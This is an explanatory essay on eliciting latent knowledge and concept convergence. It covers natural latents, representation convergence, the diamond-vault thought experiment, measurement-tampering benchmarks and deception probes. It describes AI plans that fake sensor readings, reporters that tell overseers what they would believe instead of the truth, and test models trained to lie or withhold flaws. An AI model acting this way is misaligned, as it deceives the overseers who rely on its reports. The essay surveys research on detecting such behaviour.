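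Kosoy would give the AI the person's utility function and initial beliefs, along with better sensors and a programmable computer, so that it could learn more than the person can. Her proposal leaves open what the AI can guarantee when two hypotheses predict the same observations but imply different utilities, as real and perfectly faked diamonds might. A fixed core could also be a burden, because if it included ghosts, every hypothesis would have to include claims about them.

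One commenter on Wentworth's essay, like Barnett's critics, separates finding the right variable from making the agent care about it. The commenter expects an advanced AI to understand people's concepts from ordinary English, which would solve the first problem. Wentworth replies that the AI may well contain the variable, but designers can't reward the right thing unless they can specify which variable it is.

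### Concepts that any learner would find

Translation would be much easier if different minds tended to arrive at the same concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they do, because of how the world is organised. In Wentworth's example, you can learn something about other trees by examining one, and an alien could discover this pattern without knowing any human language.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be recoverable from another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Each variable must satisfy mediation, which means that once you know the variable, learning more about one part tells you nothing further about the other. Alice can be sure that her variable follows from Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and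 only if hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work it out. A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

Temperature is a good example. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, you can measure the temperature from either of two well-separated portions, so redundancy holds, at least very nearly. Once you know the temperature, you can learn practically nothing about the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion from those in the other, so mediation holds too. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, because any model that explains what the two portions have in common must contain something equivalent to temperature, even if it doesn't include atoms.

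The proof has two steps. First, Bob's variable must contain whatever the two portions have in common, because it explains everything that connects them. This includes temperature, so Bob's variable determines temperature. The second step is the converse. Bob might use a complete description of the first portion as his variable, since it leaves nothing about that portion to learn. Alice's variable can follow from this description only if the first portion alone determines it. The same argument applies to the second portion.

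The result holds approximately when its conditions are approximately true. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. On average, seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in a batch.

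Wentworth and Lorell also give informal reasons to expect natural latents in many minds. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so it suits a system with limited capacity. It also contains everything that can be worked out from either part alone, so it suits a system that can't rely on any single observation.

However, two parts of the world may have no natural latent. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but an AI that discovers nuclear physics will predict some things better than its designers can. The guarantee would then cover only the parts of the world that both predict alike. It also does not show where Alice's concept is in Bob's model, or give Bob any reason to pursue it. The natural latent may also be narrower than the concept people use. Two chips from the same blue diamond share traces of boron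 as well as their carbon structure, so a variable that explains everything they share must include the boron.

### Whether trained models agree

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each photograph or sentence as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Huh and colleagues found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between points representing the same things become more similar across the two kinds of model.

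Some measures of this agreement compare the whole arrangement of points, and others compare only each point's nearest neighbours. Suppose two models represent diamond, graphite, coal, glass and cubic zirconia, a common imitation of diamond. A model trained on photographs might place glass and cubic zirconia nearest to diamond, while one trained on chemistry books might place graphite and coal nearest. The two models would have no overlap in diamond's two nearest neighbours.

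*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large models can appear to agree by chance. On measures that compare the whole arrangement of examples, the score that unrelated models get by chance rises with the number of dimensions the models use. By contrast, with 1,001 examples and ten neighbours each, unrelated models share 1 per cent of neighbours on average, whatever their size. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high match by chance is more likely. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

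To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples, so that a photograph might be paired with the wrong caption, and repeated the comparison to see what scores chance could produce. After this correction, the trend toward agreement on the whole arrangement largely disappeared. Agreement remained on which examples were nearest neighbours, but not on how far away they were.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the search for the best layers. They consider it an open question whether models converge on the whole arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is harder to interpret.

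Some of the agreement may come from similar model designs rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means identical, untrained models scored 0.864 for similarity and trained models only 0.612, so similar designs seem to produce a lot of similarity by themselves. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper concludes that models share a way of taking in text but not a way of reasoning about it.

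Other results support convergence. According to *Representing Beauty* (2025), Jha and colleagues translated between different models' representations without matched examples to learn from. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found, for each word, the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases the chance of the model producing that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately matched the directions in one model to those in another, including for words it wasn't fitted on. When the researchers rotated a word's direction into the text input of an image generator, the object in the picture changed. This work is closer to what an AI designer needs because it suggests a way to find a concept in one model by starting from another.

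*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this uncertainty to an old puzzle in philosophy, the disjunction problem. An internal state that is active for both diamonds and good imitations might represent "diamond" and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "diamond or good imitation" and always be right. Even a perfect match between two models would not settle which it represents. That paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks. But most of the evidence for convergence comes from models of images and text, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored convergence in models that predict the effects of actions, the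 kind an agent making diamonds would need.

### From diamonds to genuine smiles

Diamond is close to the most favourable case for convergence. Almost any fragment has the same density and hardness and bends light the same way, so learners with quite different instruments could arrive at the same category. Cubic zirconia looks similar but is much denser. But some buyers want only mined diamonds, and a learner that had found the category "diamond" would still have to learn of that preference.

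A single smile reveals much less about joy than the flips did about Carol's coin. In the earlier example, half the smiles were joyful, so an observer started with 1 bit of uncertainty about each. Given the figures for the crease around the eyes, checking for it reduces that uncertainty only to 0.986 bits, whereas redundancy requires it to be close to 0, as it was for the coin. Longer observation may work better, just as 1,000 flips reveal more than one. If someone is enjoying a party, either half of the evening may be enough to show it, so different learners might agree more readily about who is happy than about which smiles are genuine.

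The category "genuine smile" could also split into several, as Demski describes for depression. A more advanced psychology might have separate variables for relief, amusement, affection and the wish to please, and none for joy. The people who asked for genuine smiles would then have to say which of these they had wanted, as with carbon-14. Models that matched on all the psychology wouldn't settle that, since two people who agree about why a shop assistant is smiling may still disagree about whether the smile counts as genuine.

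Models that learn from human writing may also converge on human mistakes. For example, several models could learn from books and articles that the crease around the eyes marks true enjoyment, and then agree about which smiles are genuine but be wrong about many of them.

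## Asking an AI what its cameras do not show

If an AI's world model distinguishes diamonds from good imitations, its designers may be able to ask the AI whether the thing in front of the camera is a diamond, instead of searching the model for the right variable. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider how to train an AI to answer such questions honestly. They use "latent knowledge" to mean information that a model uses internally but that its outputs don't reveal.

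The example is a vault that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. People can watch the room through a camera but don't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI does it for them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos.

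Some of those actions may be too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan might leave a fake in the diamond's place or interfere with the camera, and the predicted video would look as good as if the diamond were safe. Extra cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan may get past any number of sensors. People would then be in an endless contest with the AI meant to protect the diamond.

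The predictor may already contain the missing fact. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, it presumably encodes the fact that something replaced the diamond or altered the picture. People who could extract that fact could reject the plan without understanding how it worked.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

The obvious way to extract the fact is to add a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter. It reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Designers can train it on simple situations, where people can follow everything that happens and be sure of the answer, but they can only hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

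At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's account of the world into human terms. Suppose the predictor records what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or far away. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of the three descriptions fits. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief.

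| What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for an obvious fake | A lump of glass | No | No |
| A thief secretly swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |
| Nothing, but a fault hides it from the camera | An empty pedestal | Yes | No |

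People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters' answers match those labels. The reporters differ only in the last two cases, where people would be wrong. The perfect fake is the dangerous case, because an AI that searched for plans the human simulator rated highly would again favour plans that fool people.

If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better, just as the labeller's beliefs explained her strawberry labels better than the strawberries did. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes an agent can learn, every robustly capable agent will copy them and so be dishonest. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may or may not produce a dishonest agent, just as it may produce either of two goals that perform equally well in training.

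### Three attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a training method. A "breaker" then describes a possible situation in which the resulting reporter would give a plainly wrong answer even though the predictor has the right one. One plausible situation is enough to reject the method, however rarely it would arise. The breaker must stick to straightforward questions, such as whether the diamond has left the room, and avoid debatable ones, such as whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond.

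One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool human observers. The operator knows what she did, so the designers can use her answers as labels. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera system. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check only 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers is then penalized in training for its wrong answers.

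The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100. This reporter does as well in training as the translator, but it misses any plan that relies on physics unknown to people. Even if the designers used AI assistants to teach people more physics, some plans might still be beyond what people understand, because the vault's AI may pick up such knowledge in training far more easily than any assistant could discover and explain it.

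Another proposal is to favour simple reporters, because a translator only has to define a few human concepts in the predictor's terms, whereas a simulator needs a whole account of how people reason. However, the length of that account doesn't grow with the predictor. Suppose it takes a million bits. If the predictor represents objects such as diamonds, the translator might need only 10,000 bits. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator has to build up from fields to atoms, molecules and objects, which might take several million bits, and a preference for simplicity would then select the simulator.

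The third proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes its results. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has established that a thief takes the diamond. The simulator cannot answer until the predictor has produced the predicted video, because a person's belief depends on what the video shows. Designers could therefore penalise reporters that rely on results from late in the computation.

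The breaker's counterexample is a thief who first ensures that the camera will show a diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond later. Before the theft, the predictor can determine what people will believe but not yet whether the diamond will be there. A bad reporter could output "yes" as soon as it determined either that the diamond would be safe or that people would think so, so it would often finish sooner than an honest one.

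Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to every method they tried, though they thought some of the methods had exposed weaknesses in the counterexamples. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. The Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, wrote in a post about its contest for solutions that the problem was unsolved in the worst case, but that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

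### When all the sensors agree

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a version of the vault out of short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list that stands for the vault, and later steps may remove it. Three measurements then check for the diamond's shine, hardness and name. The measurements were always right for 5,000 trusted programs. Among another 20,000 programs, one in five of those with three positive measurements had no diamond.

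The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements from the text of each program. They then tried to tell from the model's internal activity which positive reports were false, without using the right answers for the untrusted programs.

One of the researchers' best methods uses failed tampering. If one sensor reports a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity to tell these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to programs on which every sensor reported a diamond.

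The researchers measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen real diamond a better score than a randomly chosen false report. The probe scored 0.93, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers used its scores to set a threshold meant to let through about 5 per cent of false reports, and it let through 3.8 per cent. The paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether the methods came close to a probe trained on the right answers.

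Three other sets of examples were harder. One contained stories about an AI with a profit target and an auditor who checks the company's money in three ways. The same method did best there but was far from perfect, and some other probes ranked false successes above real ones. In a set of programs with tests, no method beat the simplest alternatives. The language model was poor at predicting those test results, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.97 for the vault's sensors. It may not have represented whether the programs were correct, in which case no probe could have extracted that information.

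Roger and colleagues expect tampering to be easier to detect than other hidden facts, because botched attempts leave inconsistent sensor readings. They also think that detecting it would be enough for many tasks. For example, people who let an AI run a power plant mainly need to know whether the plant is really generating electricity. Detecting tampering would help less with outcomes that no sensor can measure soon afterwards, such as whether a line of research will turn out well.

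The researchers made the false reports themselves rather than training an AI to produce them, so no AI had learned to avoid the detector. The method also uses botched attempts as training examples, and it would have none if an AI left no botched attempts behind.

### Right answers inside a model that gives wrong ones

A more direct test of the two reporters needs a model that contains the right answer but gives a different one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by further training each of eight base models separately on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In one set of arithmetic questions, a sum counted as right for Bob if its first digit was one too high, so the model would accept 21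 + 14 = 45.

The probes were trained only on Alice's questions, which the model answers correctly, so a probe could learn to find either the right answer or whatever the model was about to say. Bob's questions distinguish the two because the model's answers to them can be wrong.

Most of the probes still found the right answer. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that finds the truth as well as a probe can on Alice's questions. The researchers then trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best of these probes had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for following Bob's errors and a ceiling of 0.87, so they recovered about three-quarters of the gap.

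The network processes text in a series of layers, and the results depended heavily on which layer the probe read. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on questions people can check. That rule worked for these models, but someone using it on a new model couldn't confirm that it had worked on the questions that matter, because people can't check those answers.

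They also tested methods that need no labels. One looks for a pattern in the network that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. This method rarely followed the model's wrong answers but recovered only 54 per cent of the gap on the hard questions. Consistency alone can't guarantee truth, as Christiano and colleagues had warned when they considered similar checks. A person fooled by a perfect fake is being consistent when they believe that the diamond is there and don't believe that it is gone.

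Another approach is to flag suspicious predictions without trying to find the right answer. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as distinguishing predictions that the diamond will actually stay from predictions that someone will tamper with the cameras. Mallen and colleagues built a detector that learned a model's normal activity on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a warning would be enough to reject a plan for the vault, although a plan that was unusual but involved no tampering might also trigger it.

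These results are encouraging because the probes mostly learned the right reading from training data that fitted both. But the models made errors only when a particular name appeared, and people already knew the answers to the questions, whereas the vault's AI might have information that no person has.

### Probes and honest reports since 2025

Later work on detecting deception has run into the same ambiguity. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and its task is to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, "the truth" and "the answer the task calls for" have identical labels. With rivals the labels are opposite, so a probe that scores 0.1 at finding the truth must score 0.9 at finding the answer the task calls for.

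At the final layer, probes trained only on ally conversations scored near zero at finding the truth in rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned through reward to answer falsely in every rival conversation tested. So the information was present, but labels from ally conversations alone had not picked it out. The better probes, however, needed correct labels for conversations in which the model answered falsely, and the vault's owners have no such labels for tampering they can't detect. The paper also cautions that being able to read the truth from a model doesn't show that the model believes or uses it.

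Some weaknesses are easier to fix. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) notes that deception probes can score above 0.96 on clean tests and then fail when the kind of text changes. Training probes on a wider range of styles raised their average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983, for models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. But designers can easily supply new writing styles, but not labelled examples of fakes that nobody can recognise. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage, as well as deception that a model never puts into words, but its probes also learn from examples that somebody has marked as false.

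Other researchers have built something closer to a reporter that people can question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer plain-English questions about another model's internal activity. Its training tasks include predicting nearby text and answering questions about the other model's instructions, so the researchers can check the answers without judging hidden facts about the world. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle trained further on the activity of models with a secret word could develop a blind spot for the concept it was supposed to report.

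Secret words have become a common test. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a weaker model acting as an auditor tried to discover what a stronger one was hiding, and succeeded more often when it also had information from inside the stronger model. The same kind of information from before the secret training didn't help, so the improvement came from the secret. But a person can easily check a word the auditor has named, unlike a report about a perfect fake.

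Two methods try to make the model itself report honestly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona inside the model, which can draw on the model's internal states when it reports. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) exposes a model to evaluators of varying quality during training and tells it how good each one is. In use, the model then behaves as if its evaluator were ideal. ARC's breaker would also object to this method, because the model might learn to satisfy the most thorough evaluator that people can provide, who would still miss whatever people don't understand.

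The test models are also improving. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that earlier ones fall short in several respects. They trained models to look for security flaws in code but to withhold what they find if they think their overseer doesn't know the answer. They say a useful test model should withhold only in those cases, resist attempts to extract the answer, and still know more than the overseer. A model that had lost the ability to find flaws would have nothing to report. This setting is closer to the vault than a question marked with Bob's name is, because the model's behaviour depends on what the overseer can check.

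### Is the worst case too demanding?

Many people who are optimistic about alignment would not demand a method that survives every counterexample. According to Christiano and colleagues, some expect that training on easy questions will in practice produce honest answers to hard ones, however intelligent the AI is. Others expect the problem to arise only with superintelligent systems, and think that weaker AIs, which people can still supervise, will help solve it before then.

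Mallen's probes support the first group, since they usually found the truth even though their training would have rewarded a different reading equally well. If learners also tend to converge on the same categories, a predictor may well represent diamonds in a form that is easy to translate. The counterexamples would still be possible, but ordinary training might seldom produce such networks.

Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks may never work the way their examples do. They want a method that works regardless, because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also think the stricter goal may be easier to work towards, because they can try out many training methods on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment.

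Experiments are also limited because researchers can only grade a reporter on questions whose answers they know, so they have to simulate an overseer and hide the answer from it. Success across many such tests would make it more likely that the reporter is the translator, but would not show how it behaves when the researchers do not know the answer either. This uncertainty is a good reason to continue the theoretical work, but not to reject a probe that works most of the time. Mallen and colleagues point out that even a reporter no more accurate than people is useful if it makes different mistakes.

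How useful the reporter is depends on how the AI uses it. Suppose 10,000 plans look good on camera and 100 of them lose the diamond. A reporter that misses 4 per cent of the bad plans and approves all the good ones leaves four bad plans among the 9,904 it approves. If the AI picked one of these at random, the chance of losing the diamond would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,500. But the AI searches for the plan whose video scores best, and if faking the picture scores higher than guarding the diamond, it will choose one of the four.
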